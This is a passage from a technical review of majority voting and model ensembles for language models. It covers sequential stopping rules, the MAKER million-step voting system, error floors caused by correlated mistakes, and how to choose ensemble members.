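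Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's stopping rule, the Martingale Majority Certificate, combines two such simultaneous bets, one on the current leader against the runner-up and the other on the leader against all remaining answers combined. Sampling stops when both stakes reach 1/ε. Their theorem assumes that the current leader is no more common than its opponent at every round, so it does not directly cover runs in which the leader changes.

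The rule was tested on MATH-500 with a limit of 100 samples per question and ε at 10%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B used 74.9 samples on average and scored 62.2%, the same as with all 100. A smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model used 86.5 samples on average. Raising ε to 40% reduced the larger model's average only to 73.1, probably because many questions reached the limit without a certificate at either setting.

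They then trained the model, without any answer key, to widen the gap between its two most common answers. The average number of samples fell from 74.9 to 67.2, and the vote's accuracy rose to 85.6%. But such training also reduces the number of samples needed for a certificate on questions where the most common answer is wrong.

### Answers that have not appeared yet

The bet against all remaining answers combined is stricter than it needs to be. In the example with shares of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, the answers other than the leader and the runner-up together have 40%, the same as the leader, so the rule will hardly ever certify the leader, however many votes it collects.

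In *CITE*, Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026) replace this bet with a limit on how common an unseen answer could be. After *t* samples, the limit is the smallest *u* for which (1 − *u*)^*t*/*u* is at most ε/3. The numerator is the probability that an answer with share *u* has not appeared. Dividing by *u* accounts for the number of such answers, since at most 1/*u* answers can have a share of *u* or more. With ε at 5%, the limit is 35% after 12 samples and 6.6% after 100.

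CITE certifies an answer when the stake on it against its strongest observed rival reaches 3/ε and a lower confidence limit on its share exceeds the limit for unseen answers. The stake and the two limits can each fail with a probability of at most ε/3, so the probability that any of them fails is at most ε. The expected number of samples depends on the answer's share and its lead, but not on the number of possible answers.

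In one simulation with a spread of answers meant to resemble a language model's, CITE certified the leader in 93% of runs within 512 samples, while the Martingale Majority Certificate did so in at most 0.2% of runs even with 2,048. The difference was smaller with real models. On a set of olympiad-level science problems, where one model gave about 250 different answers per problem, CITE certified about twice as many leaders as the Martingale Majority Certificate. The two rules performed about equally well on emergency-room cases, where Qwen3-30B's answers were so concentrated that CITE certified the leader in at least 98% of cases, after an average of about 12 samples. Certification does not show that the model's most common triage decision is correct.

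The guarantee applies only to an answer chosen before sampling starts. A builder can meet this condition by taking the most common answer from a small first batch and testing it on new samples. Ota and colleagues leave open whether a version that always tests the most common answer so far would be as efficient.

### Refusing when the budget is too small

A close vote may need more samples than the budget allows, so *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the option of refusing to answer. Its rule estimates the gap between the two most common answers as samples arrive. If the gap is clearly large, the rule waits for a run of identical answers and then returns the majority answer. Otherwise, it uses the remaining budget if that would be enough for a reliable vote, and refuses to answer if not.

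The proven limit applies to the probability that the rule answers and also misses the modal answer. The error rate among the questions it answers can be higher. If the limit is 5% and the rule answers only half of the questions, up to 10% of its answers could miss the modal answer.

The proof also requires far more samples than most systems use. With two possible answers and 95% confidence, the margin of error around the estimated gap is above 3 after 16 identical answers, although the gap can't exceed 1. It takes more than 60 identical answers for the margin to drop below 1. Liu and colleagues' experiments with language models had 16 stored answers per question and used a narrower margin with no proved guarantee. On grade-school mathematics, the rule drew 22.3% fewer samples than a fixed vote of eight and refused to answer 18.8% of the questions. On harder competition problems, 82.5% of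 its answers were correct, but it refused to answer about half of the difficult questions.

Their simulations also show that such a rule can fail if its margin depends only on the sample variance. The first few answers are often identical, which makes both the variance and the margin zero. On distributions where the gap was below the required threshold, the rule wrongly certified that the gap met it in about a third of runs. With an extra term that depends only on the number of samples, there were no false certificates in 200,000 runs.

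### Voting at every step of a long task

Small error rates matter more when a task has many steps that all have to be right. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of steps gets through 100 steps without error only 37% of the time, and has practically no chance of getting through a million.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system called MAKER that votes on every step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. MAKER completed all of them without a mistake, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not use extended reasoning.

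Each call to the model covers one move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy that determines the next move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position. The following call receives that move and position but none of the earlier text, so the prompt does not grow.

Splitting the task into single moves also keeps the cost of voting low. If each call produced several moves, two votes would match only if every move matched. At a 1% error rate per move, Meyerson and colleagues' formula puts the cost for groups of 100 moves at 2.7 times the cost for single moves, and for groups of 1,000 at about 23,000 times. The true difference is probably larger, because the formula assumes that only one wrong sequence competes with the right one, which favours large groups.

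### First to lead by *k* votes

MAKER keeps sampling a step until one candidate has *k* more votes than any other. In this part, *p* is the model's success rate on a step instead of its error rate. In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to the same candidate, and the right one wins with a probability of

1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

This is a case of the gambler's ruin problem, in which two players bet until one has won a fixed amount from the other. Every sequence of votes that ends with a win for the right candidate contains exactly *k* more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping right and wrong votes throughout gives a sequence that ends with a win for the wrong candidate and is ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k* times as probable. All the winning and losing sequences pair up this way, so the odds of success are (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* to 1.

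With *p* at 0.99, the odds are 99^*k* to 1:

| Required lead *k* | Chance of error on one step | Chance of completing 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 98.9% |

Each extra vote in the required lead *k* makes an error about 99 times less likely, so the system can handle a task about 99 times as long with the same reliability. The required *k* therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a billion steps, *k* = 5 gives a 90% chance of success.

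The average number of votes per step is about *k*/(2*p* − 1), which is 4.1 for *k* = 4. A fixed vote of seven uses more samples and is still wrong about 33 times as often. Stopping early uses fewer samples because almost all the votes agree.

A fixed lead works only if *p* is well above one half. If *p* is 0.51 and *k* is 3, the wrong candidate wins 47% of the time. The betting rules avoid this by sampling more when the vote is close, but a rule with a fixed *k* relies on an estimate of *p* from a trial run. Meyerson and colleagues estimated *p* for several models on a sample of steps, then used the results to choose both the model and *k*. GPT-4.1 mini, for which a lead of three was enough, was cheaper for the whole task than either the model with the lowest price per token or the one with the lowest error rate.

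### Discarding suspicious responses

MAKER discards every response that is longer than 750 tokens or not in the required format, and samples a replacement. Meyerson and colleagues found that a response usually ran long because the model had made an early mistake and then kept reasoning without making progress. The error rate was around 10% for responses beyond about 700 tokens, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Badly formatted responses often contained the same kind of confused reasoning.

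Long responses were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. The main benefit was fewer steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent and equally likely on every step, this would happen on only one or two steps in the whole task. When the system accepted long responses, it happened far more often, especially if a program also tried to repair bad formatting.

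One step needed 18 votes, far more than any other. The right move was to take disk 2 from the third peg. In the published examples of wrong votes, the model read the list of disks on that peg from the wrong end, so it treated the largest disk, disk 14, as the top one and moved disk 13 onto it. Two wrong candidates contained this illegal move but described the resulting position differently. Since MAKER counts two votes as equal only if both the move and the position match, the wrong votes were split between them. This made it easier for the right move to win, much as in the earlier example with three wrong answers. Further samples confirmed that the right move was the most common response.

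### Steps on which the usual answer is wrong

The calculation for a million steps assumes the same success rate on every step. If the model's most common action is wrong on some steps, requiring a larger lead makes failure more likely on those steps. For example, if the right action gets 40% of the votes and a single wrong one gets 60%, the right one wins 23% of the time with *k* = 3 and 2% with *k* = 10.

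For a 90% chance of completing the puzzle, the expected number of failed steps has to be at most about 0.105. A single step where the most common action is wrong would probably ruin the run. If voting fails on every such step, these steps must be rarer than 0.105 in 1,048,575, or about one in ten million.

Steps can also be dangerous when the model chooses the right action more often than any other. If the model were right 60% of the time on ten of the million steps, its average error rate would rise by less than 0.0004 percentage points, which no trial run would detect. But with *k* = 3, each of these steps would fail 23% of the time, and the chance of getting through all ten would be 7%.

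A trial run of ordinary size can't rule this out. Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps and found none on which both runs were wrong. With 95% confidence, that result only limits double errors to about 0.03% of steps, or roughly 300 in the full task. The successful run itself is much stronger evidence that such steps are rare in this puzzle.

Meyerson and colleagues consider the assumption of equal, independent errors reasonable for this puzzle because its steps are so alike, but they report that a few steps had much higher error rates "for no apparent reason". They warn that one such step can be enough to make a long task fail. Their suggestions include rewording the prompt between votes, adding other random changes to it and using different models.

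### Less regular tasks

The puzzle is unusually well suited to the method because the steps are all of the same kind and a short rule, which the researchers wrote into the prompt, determines every move. Meyerson and colleagues point out that an ordinary program could also solve the puzzle. They chose it to test whether a model can reliably carry out a known plan, not whether it can devise one.

The paper also reports a small experiment in which the system has to divide up the task itself. Some agents propose ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, others vote on the proposals, and the process repeats until the parts are simple enough to solve directly. Agents then vote on how to combine the partial results. As the number of votes increased, accuracy rose to 100% on products of two five-digit numbers and about 95% on products of two six-digit numbers. Multiplication has exact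 answers and well-known ways to divide it. Counting identical votes does not work for tasks without exact answers, such as drafting a contract or planning a research project.

In many such tasks, the parts can be used to check one another. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) analyses this case with methods from the theory of error-correcting codes. In its example of a four-step proof, some agents judge single steps and others test whether groups of steps fit together. A passed test clears every step in its group, but a failed test identifies the faulty step only if all the others are already known to be sound. The theory predicts how many parts remain unresolved when agents abstain, tests time out or messages get lost. It assumes that every verdict an agent delivers is correct, so it does not cover agents that are confidently wrong or that fail together.

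## Why more votes stop helping

On each question, a vote among samples from one model converges exponentially fast to the modal answer, the one the model gives most often. Over a set of questions, the vote's error rate therefore approaches a floor equal to the share of questions whose modal answer is wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) prove this limit for any number of possible answers in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*.

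### Why hard questions get worse

In the earlier example with 80% easier and 20% harder questions, voting has the following effect if each question has two possible answers:

| Votes | Error on easier questions | Error on harder questions | Error on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 80% | 24.0% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 89.6% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 94.2% | 19.5% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 98.0% | 19.7% |
| Limit | 0% | 100% | 20.0% |

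On a harder question, one attempt is right 20% of the time. For the majority to be right, more than half of the attempts must be right, which becomes less likely as the number of votes grows. Out of 1,000 questions, a very large vote corrects the 80 errors that a single attempt makes on the easier questions, but it loses the 40 correct answers that a single attempt gives on the harder ones. The number of errors therefore falls from 240 to 200.

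The error rate is lowest with five votes and then rises slightly. Beyond five, more votes barely improve accuracy on the easier questions but continue to make lucky correct answers rarer on the harder ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič note that Lingjiao Chen and colleagues used such a mixture of easy and hard questions in 2024 to explain why the accuracy of real voting can rise and then fall as votes are added.

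The possible gain also depends on how much a model's answers vary. For questions with two possible answers, Fortuna and Bertalanič prove that a very large vote can change the average accuracy by at most 2*a*(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*), where *a* is the accuracy of one sample and *r* is the error correlation. In the 80/20 example, this puts the vote's error rate between 3.2% and 44.8%, the same range found earlier from the mean and variance of the wrong votes.

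Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on five sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. Going from 2 votes to 30 raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points per set. On grade-school mathematics, a single sample was right 34.3% of the time and at least one of 30 samples was right on 54.4% of the problems, but voting closed almost none of this gap. The researchers also estimated how often each model gave each answer to each question and used these frequencies to predict the result of voting. The predictions were off by about 0.5 percentage points on average.

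The prompts in these tests asked for the answer before the reasoning, which probably made the samples more alike. Two models reasoned first anyway, and their error correlation was 0.66, compared with 0.81 for the others. Going from 1 vote to 30 raised the two models' accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points. Raising the temperature for Qwen2.5 7B also lowered the correlation and made it more likely that at least one sample was right, but it did not make the vote more accurate because the extra variety was mostly among wrong answers.

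### Losses on most questions, gains on average

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, counted the questions on which voting lowers accuracy. Two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, answered each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond at least 64 times. A vote of 64 answers was less likely to be right than a single answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Voting still raised average accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

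Both results can hold because the count includes losses of any size. If a model answers a question correctly 3% of the time and the vote never does, that question counts as a loss. Gains were rarer but could be larger, up to 66 points on one question for Qwen, compared with a largest loss of 47. High counts are also normal for weak models such as Llama, which was barely better than guessing. If a model's preferences among four options were unrelated to the truth, its most common answer would be wrong on about three quarters of the questions, and voting would lower its accuracy on all of them.

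Voting is still the better choice here for someone who cares only about average accuracy. The losses would matter more if a builder could tell in advance which questions to vote on. Bahuguna raised Qwen's accuracy to 48.6% by using the answer key to pick the best of seven vote sizes for each question. Some of that gain comes from choosing and scoring the vote sizes on the same samples, and Bahuguna's corrected estimate corresponds to an accuracy of about 44% to 46%.

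Without the answer key, Bahuguna tried a rule based on agreement. If at least 75% of the first eight samples agreed, the rule returned their answer, and otherwise it took a vote of 64. Qwen's accuracy was 36.8%, practically the same as with 64 votes on every question, with 37% fewer samples. Agreement was a poor guide to correctness. On the questions where at least 75% of all samples agreed, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and only 28.6% for Llama.

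### Answers that are wrong every time

In the extreme case, every sample gives the same wrong answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) summarises a 2025 study of such errors by Tan and colleagues. They drew 15 samples per question and tested a detector that treats variation in meaning among the samples as a sign of error. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.88 when the wrong answers varied, but 0.46 when every sample gave the same wrong answer. Larger models did not make fewer of these errors.

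Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course had drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Each participant wrote their own prompts and sampled 50 answers per question. In 77% of the cases on GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. On 28% of the questions, every participant who tested GPT-4.1 found that at least 80% of the answers agreed but at most 30% were right. Since the prompts differed, rewording them is unlikely to fix most of these errors.

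The smaller GPT-4.1 mini's answers were less consistent than GPT-4.1's but slightly more accurate, at 52% compared with 48%. The course had not recorded the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions. Both models scored 48%, and GPT-4.1's answers were again more consistent.

Some of the agreement between votes came from the position of an answer rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. Shuffling the options before each vote should make the errors caused by position vary between votes, so that voting can reduce them. Other consistent errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since Ding found a few questions that looked ambiguous or mislabelled.

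Newer models also make consistent errors. In a small check by Ding with ten samples per question, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 GPQA questions, and was wrong on 36% of those. Bahuguna cites a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. In 60% of the errors, the answers to differently worded versions of the question were at least 80% consistent. A stronger model can make far fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be no easier to detect by checking whether its answers agree.

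Agreement is still useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In Ding's data, stopping early cut the number of samples by 60% on average without raising the error rate.

### The error floor for different models

An ensemble of different models has a similar floor if some questions mislead most of them. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) calculate this floor with a Gaussian copula, which links variables through correlated normal distributions without changing how each behaves on its own. They consider questions with two possible answers and assume that all models have the same error rate *e* and that every pair is equally correlated.

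For each question, every model gets a hidden score:

score = √ρ × *U* + √(1 − ρ) × *V*

*U* is the same for all the models and can be thought of as how easy the question is. *V* is drawn separately for each model. Both follow the standard normal distribution, so the score does too, and the scores of any two models have a correlation of ρ. A model is wrong when its score is below Φ⁻¹(*e*), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. Each model is therefore wrong on a share *e* of the questions.

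Once *U* is fixed, the models err independently, each with a probability of

Φ((Φ⁻¹(*e*) − √ρ × *U*)/√(1 − ρ))

A very large vote is wrong when this probability is above one half, which happens when *U* is below Φ⁻¹(*e*)/√ρ. The share of such questions is the error floor:

error floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(*e*)/√ρ)

For an error rate of 30% and a latent correlation ρ of 0.4, the floor is about 20%. Φ⁻¹(0.3) is −0.524, dividing by √0.4, or 0.632, gives −0.829, and Φ(−0.829) is about 0.20. The floor approaches zero as ρ approaches 0, and it approaches the error rate of a single model as ρ approaches 1.

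| Latent correlation | Floor if each model errs on 10% | Floor if each errs on 20% | Floor if each errs on 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003% | 0.4% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 2% | 9% | 20% |
| 0.55 | 4% | 13% | 24% |
| 0.8 | 8% | 17% | 28% |

Turkmen and colleagues found a mean latent correlation of 0.55 among 12 models on medical questions, and 0.90 among models that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They show that, under their assumptions, no other way of combining the answers beats a majority vote, so the floor on the error rate comes from the models' shared errors, not the voting rule.

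The latent correlation is usually higher than the phi correlation between two models' right and wrong answers. With an error rate of 30% and a latent correlation of 0.4, two models are both wrong on 14.2% of the questions, which gives a phi of only about 0.25. Putting 0.25 into the formula would give a floor of 15% instead of 20%. To find the latent correlation for a pair of models, the software searches for the value that reproduces the share of questions both get wrong.

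For the nine judges on MNLI, the mean phi corresponds to a latent correlation of about 0.59. The formula then gives a floor of 28%, which their vote had already reached, so adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help.

The result depends on the choice of copula. For the error rate and phi of the 80/20 example, the formula gives a floor of 19%, close to the true 20%. But other sets of questions with the same error rate and phi have floors as low as 3% or as high as 45%. Turkmen and colleagues checked the copula by using it to simulate errors for their 12 models. The simulated number of models wrong at the same time had much the same distribution as in the real data. This supports the formula for those models and questions, but a builder with other data would need to repeat the check.

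Their experiments also show that adding models can raise the error rate when the combining rule has to learn from data. The rule looks up which answer was usually right for each pattern of votes. With 13 models there are 8,192 possible patterns, and the rule had only 8,000 examples to learn from in the MMLU test. Its error rate was 14.1% with six selected models and about 17.1% with all 13.

### The same weights with reasoning on and off

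Reasoning models differ from other models in many ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. Althoubi therefore used Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, which can answer with or without written reasoning using the same weights. Each model answered every question in five test sets eight times with reasoning and eight times without.

The study measured how often two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same question were identical. With reasoning on, this happened more often in all ten comparisons. Althoubi also counted the questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right, and called them the danger zone. The results for the smaller model were:

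| Test set | Wrong answers match, reasoning off | Wrong answers match, reasoning on | Danger zone, reasoning off | Danger zone, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 38% | 51% | 11% | 3% |
| AIME | 14% | 26% | 80% | 17% |
| AMC | 22% | 25% | 31% | 6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 65% | 77% | 47% | 34% |
| MMLU-Pro | 60% | 75% | 21% | 15% |

Because reasoning corrects many errors, the wrong answers in the two modes come partly from different questions, which could distort the comparison. Althoubi repeated the comparison using only questions that both modes got wrong at least twice. The wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough questions. Taken individually, several of these differences could be due to chance, so the evidence is mainly that all nine go in the same direction. The comparisons also involve only two models.

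In the danger zone, where one to three of the eight samples are right, the right answer can usually win only if the wrong votes are split. The smaller model's vote returned the right answer on 13.0% of these questions without reasoning and 6.7% with it. For the larger model, the figures were 20.1% and 14.9%. Few questions fell in this zone with reasoning on, and Althoubi does not treat the difference between reasoning and no reasoning as established.

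Reasoning makes voting less likely to correct the answer to a question in the danger zone, but it also leaves far fewer questions there. Averaged over both models and all five test sets, the share of questions in the zone fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. Outside the zone, voting still removes occasional errors and almost never produces a wrong answer from a mostly right set of samples.

On MATH-500, these effects roughly cancelled. Going from one sample to eight removed 31% of the smaller model's errors with reasoning and 32% without it. For the larger model, the shares were 29% and 30%. The smaller model's accuracy rose by only 1.6 percentage points with reasoning, compared with 5.0 without, because with reasoning it had a third as many errors to begin with. A builder who compares only these gains could wrongly conclude that voting works much worse for reasoning models.

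Althoubi suggests that concentrated errors also explain why agreement failed in Bahuguna's tests. They cannot fully explain it, because neither of Bahuguna's models was a reasoning model.

### Weighting votes by confidence

Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes, which could let a correct minority win if some samples are more trustworthy than others. The weights were based on signals such as token probabilities, response length and the number of hedging words. Across eight models and five test sets, none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than an ordinary vote after correcting for the number of tests.

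The weighted vote returned the same answer as the ordinary vote in 98.5% of cases. Where the two differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time, so the average benefit is at most about 0.2 percentage points. The tests rule out a large benefit, but too few answers differed to detect one this small. Althoubi did not test methods that discard low-confidence samples before the vote.

Bahuguna's measurements suggest why weighting votes by confidence helps so little. Weighting can improve a vote only if confidence distinguishes right from wrong sampled answers to the same question. Bahuguna found that even when a sample from Qwen2.5 7B disagreed with the most common answer, the option it chose was typically more than 700 million times as probable as the next best one. Bahuguna infers that the reasoning has already settled the answer by the time the model writes the option's letter, so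 the letter's probability no longer reflects any doubt.

Across all questions, these odds were above about 22,000 to one for 82.0% of right samples and 76.2% of wrong ones. But when Bahuguna compared right and wrong samples for the same question, the difference disappeared. High confidence was therefore a weak sign that a question was easy for the model, but it didn't help in choosing between the model's conflicting answers.

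Other signals may do better. According to Bahuguna, Taubenfeld and colleagues found in 2025 that all the confidence signals they tested could to some extent distinguish right from wrong samples for the same question. Another approach is to compare the reasoning itself. The auditing method of Yang and colleagues finds the steps where the chains of reasoning diverge and has a model judge which branch has better support. When a minority was right and a majority vote would therefore fail, the method recovered the right answer in 65% of cases on grade-school mathematics and 82% on AMC problems. Over all questions, it was only about 3 percentage points more accurate than voting, because such cases are only part of the total and an auditor can also overrule a right majority.

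### Estimates that share a bias

Averaging numerical estimates can also reduce error only so far, because averaging more samples from one model leaves its bias on each question unchanged. This limit applies even though averages, unlike votes, do not converge to a modal answer.

Fortuna and Bertalanič measured this floor on 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that can span many orders of magnitude. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate of 1,000 for a true value of 10 has an error of 2. The ensemble's answer was the geometric mean of the estimates, which averages their exponents, so 1,000 and 100,000 combine to 10,000.

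Averaged over ten models, bias on individual questions made up about 87% of the squared error. Taking more samples could therefore remove at most about 13% of it, and five samples remove four fifths of that. The mean absolute error, capped at three orders of magnitude, fell from 1.84 for one sample to 1.73 for five and 1.71 for thirty.

A model can have large biases on individual questions even if it seems unbiased overall. Qwen3 8B's errors averaged close to zero over the whole set because its overestimates on some questions offset its underestimates on others. This offsetting does not help anyone who needs the answer to one question. Raising the temperature did not help either, because it scattered the estimates more widely around much the same wrong values.

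Combining models worked better. One estimate from each of five models, all made by different developers, gave a combined mean absolute error of 1.45, compared with 1.95 for the average model and 1.80 for the best. The models' biases had a mean correlation of 0.63, so the biases partly cancelled.

Some of the remaining overlap came from faulty reference answers, such as 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the number of a person's ancestors. When Fortuna and Bertalanič left out the 144 questions where the models' median estimate was more than three orders of magnitude from the reference, the correlation fell to 0.41. However, this filter also removes questions where the reference is right and most of the models share a very large error, so 0.41 probably understates how much of their bias the models share.

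## Choosing the members and their number, and testing the result

### The best single member at equal cost

An ensemble of five models takes at least five calls per question. To compare it fairly with its best member, the builder gives that member the same budget, which could be spent on five samples and a vote or on longer reasoning. The same budget could also be spent on one answer from a larger model. It should be measured in money or time, because a call to one model can cost many times as much as a call to another.

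Under a time limit, extra votes can lower the score. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) describes an entry to AIMO 3, a competition with 50 olympiad-level problems and a five-hour limit on one graphics processor. With eight attempts per problem, the model gpt-oss-20b solved 31 problems on average. In a run with 32 attempts it solved only 26, because each attempt had less time. The larger gpt-oss-120b averaged 39.3 with eight attempts on the same hardware.

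Studies disagree on whether mixing models works better than resampling the best one. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, had a language model merge six responses into one. The merged responses won 59.1% of comparisons with GPT-4's answers when the six came from different models, and 65.7% when all six came from the best model. On its own, the best model won 53.1% and the other five won between 25.4% and 43.9%, so mixing meant replacing five of the best model's responses with weaker ones.

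They also tried three specialised models on tests of general knowledge, code and mathematics. Resampling the specialist for each test beat all 13 mixtures, but this requires knowing the kind of question in advance. When they combined the three kinds of question into one task, two mixtures did better, by less than 0.4 points.

Teng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Models Work Well Together?*, got the opposite result with 11 open models of similar size. On seven multiple-choice tests, three samples from the best model scored 71.9%, the three most accurate models together scored 74.7%, and a team chosen for both accuracy and low overlap scored 75.5%. The comparison somewhat favours the teams, because they used each model's full probabilities while the single model voted with random samples. On four of the seven tests, the chosen team was the three most accurate models.

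Frontier models can also complement one another. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among models, using 113 yes-or-no events. The best ensemble took two forecasts from a fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model but the hardest to replace. Leaving it out lowered the score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other. However, Aitchison and colleagues allowed at most three forecasts per model, which ruled out single-model ensembles, and they chose the best of 101 ensembles on the same questions they used to score it.

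Differences in quality among the members probably explain much of the disagreement. Mixing models hurt performance when one was far better than the others, and helped when they were close in quality.

The same comparison arises for people who train their own models. In the 2026 paper *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, a pooled pair of 300-million-parameter models beat a 750-million-parameter model trained on the same data. The pair roughly tied with a 600-million-parameter model that was trained on more data, with nearly the same total training compute as the pair.

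### When a weaker member helps

Suppose an ensemble averages the numerical estimates of two unbiased members. The better member's errors have a standard deviation of *s*, the weaker one's have *t*, and the correlation between them is *r*. Giving the weaker member some weight lowers the variance if *r* is below *s*/*t*. An equal-weight average has a lower variance than the better member alone only if *t*² + 2*rst* is below 3*s*². If *s* is 2 and *t* is 3, the correlation has to be below 0.67 for the best weights to help and below 0.25 for equal weights to help.

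In a vote of three on yes-or-no questions, the third member affects the result only when the other two disagree. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, model A is wrong on 100, model B is wrong on 120, and both are wrong on 60. They disagree on 100 questions, and A is right on 60 of those. Adding a third model makes the team better than A alone only if the third model is right on more than 60 of those 100.

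| Out of 1,000 questions | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong in total | 110 | 200 |
| Mean error correlation with A and B | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Wrong where A and B disagree | 45 | 25 |
| Wrong vote of A, B and this model | 105 | 85 |

Model C makes little more than half as many mistakes as D, but an ensemble with C added does worse than A alone. Adding D instead reduces the errors to 85. The builder still has to check whether three samples from A would do as well for the same money.

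### More samples or different prompts

Samples from the best model are the easiest members to add, and a good choice when much of its error varies between attempts. Changing the prompts takes little more effort, but the evidence that it helps is mixed.

Nitarach tested whether varying the prompts helps, using gpt-oss-120b on AIMO 3. With the original prompt for all eight attempts, the model solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Nitarach then replaced three, five or six of the eight prompts with other strategies, such as trying small cases first or working backwards. These mixes scored 40, 40 and 38, which also average 39.3. Nitarach concludes that more diversity makes the results worse, but each mix was run only once, and with this much noise the scores show only that there was no large gain.

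One of Nitarach's explanations, that the other prompts were weaker, is plausible. Three of them scored 37, 39 and 36 when used for all eight attempts, so any benefit from less correlated errors had to make up for lower accuracy. The other explanation is that random sampling had already brought the error correlation below zero, but the evidence for this is an artefact of the estimation method. Nitarach estimated the correlation separately for each problem from the number of right answers among *N* attempts, using a formula that always gives −1/(*N* − 1), whatever the model does. For eight attempts, that is −0.143. The correlation that limits voting comes from differences between problems, so it can't be estimated from one problem alone.

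A larger study, *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), did find that prompts change the correlation. It compared eight samples from one prompt with one sample from each of eight prompts, for five models on 12 tests. The correlation fell in 55 of the 60 combinations, by 16% on average. That added only 0.29 effective votes, and accuracy changed little and sometimes fell. In one case the correlation rose by 90%, because the new prompts pushed a very small model towards the same option letter.

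Varied prompts helped in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), a study of models that judge mathematical proofs. Twelve prompts that each targeted a different aspect of correctness beat twelve repetitions of the best single prompt, even though the repeated version used the voting threshold that turned out best. Merging the twelve into one long prompt did about as well as the basic prompt. Varying the prompts therefore seems more useful when each one makes the model look for a different kind of mistake than when they are different ways to reach the same answer.

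### Choosing among different models

Turkmen and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no questions, the best team of a given size would be the most accurate models if their errors were independent. For correlated models, they propose a greedy search based on mutual information, which measures how much a set of answers reduces the uncertainty about the right one. The search starts with the most informative model and repeatedly adds the model that contributes the most information beyond what those already chosen provide.

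On medical questions, the search picked two OpenAI models and one each from Alibaba, Moonshot and Google, whereas four of the five most accurate models were from OpenAI. The selected team had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the team of the five most accurate models. On general-knowledge questions, with six models per team, the rates were 14.1% and 14.9%. In the runs that Turkmen and colleagues list in detail, the best single models had error rates of about 16.9% on medical questions and 15.0% on general-knowledge questions. Compared with the best single model, the selected teams therefore reduced the error rate by less than one percentage point while using five or six times as many calls, and the teams of most accurate models made practically no difference.

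Favouring dissimilar models too strongly also gives poor results. A version of the search that only penalised similar answers added models with accuracies of 66% to 67% early, and the ensemble's error rate on the medical questions levelled off at around 17.3%.

Another approach keeps all the models but limits the influence of any one family. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 vision-language models from eight families on three sets of questions about images: the large VQAv2, TextVQA (which requires reading text in the image) and GQA (which requires several steps of reasoning). On VQAv2, the models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between families.

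| | VQAv2 | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 86.29% | 82.88% | 64.25% |
| All 17, weighted by accuracy | 86.70% | 85.87% | 64.02% |
| One vote per family | 86.57% | 85.27% | 64.18% |
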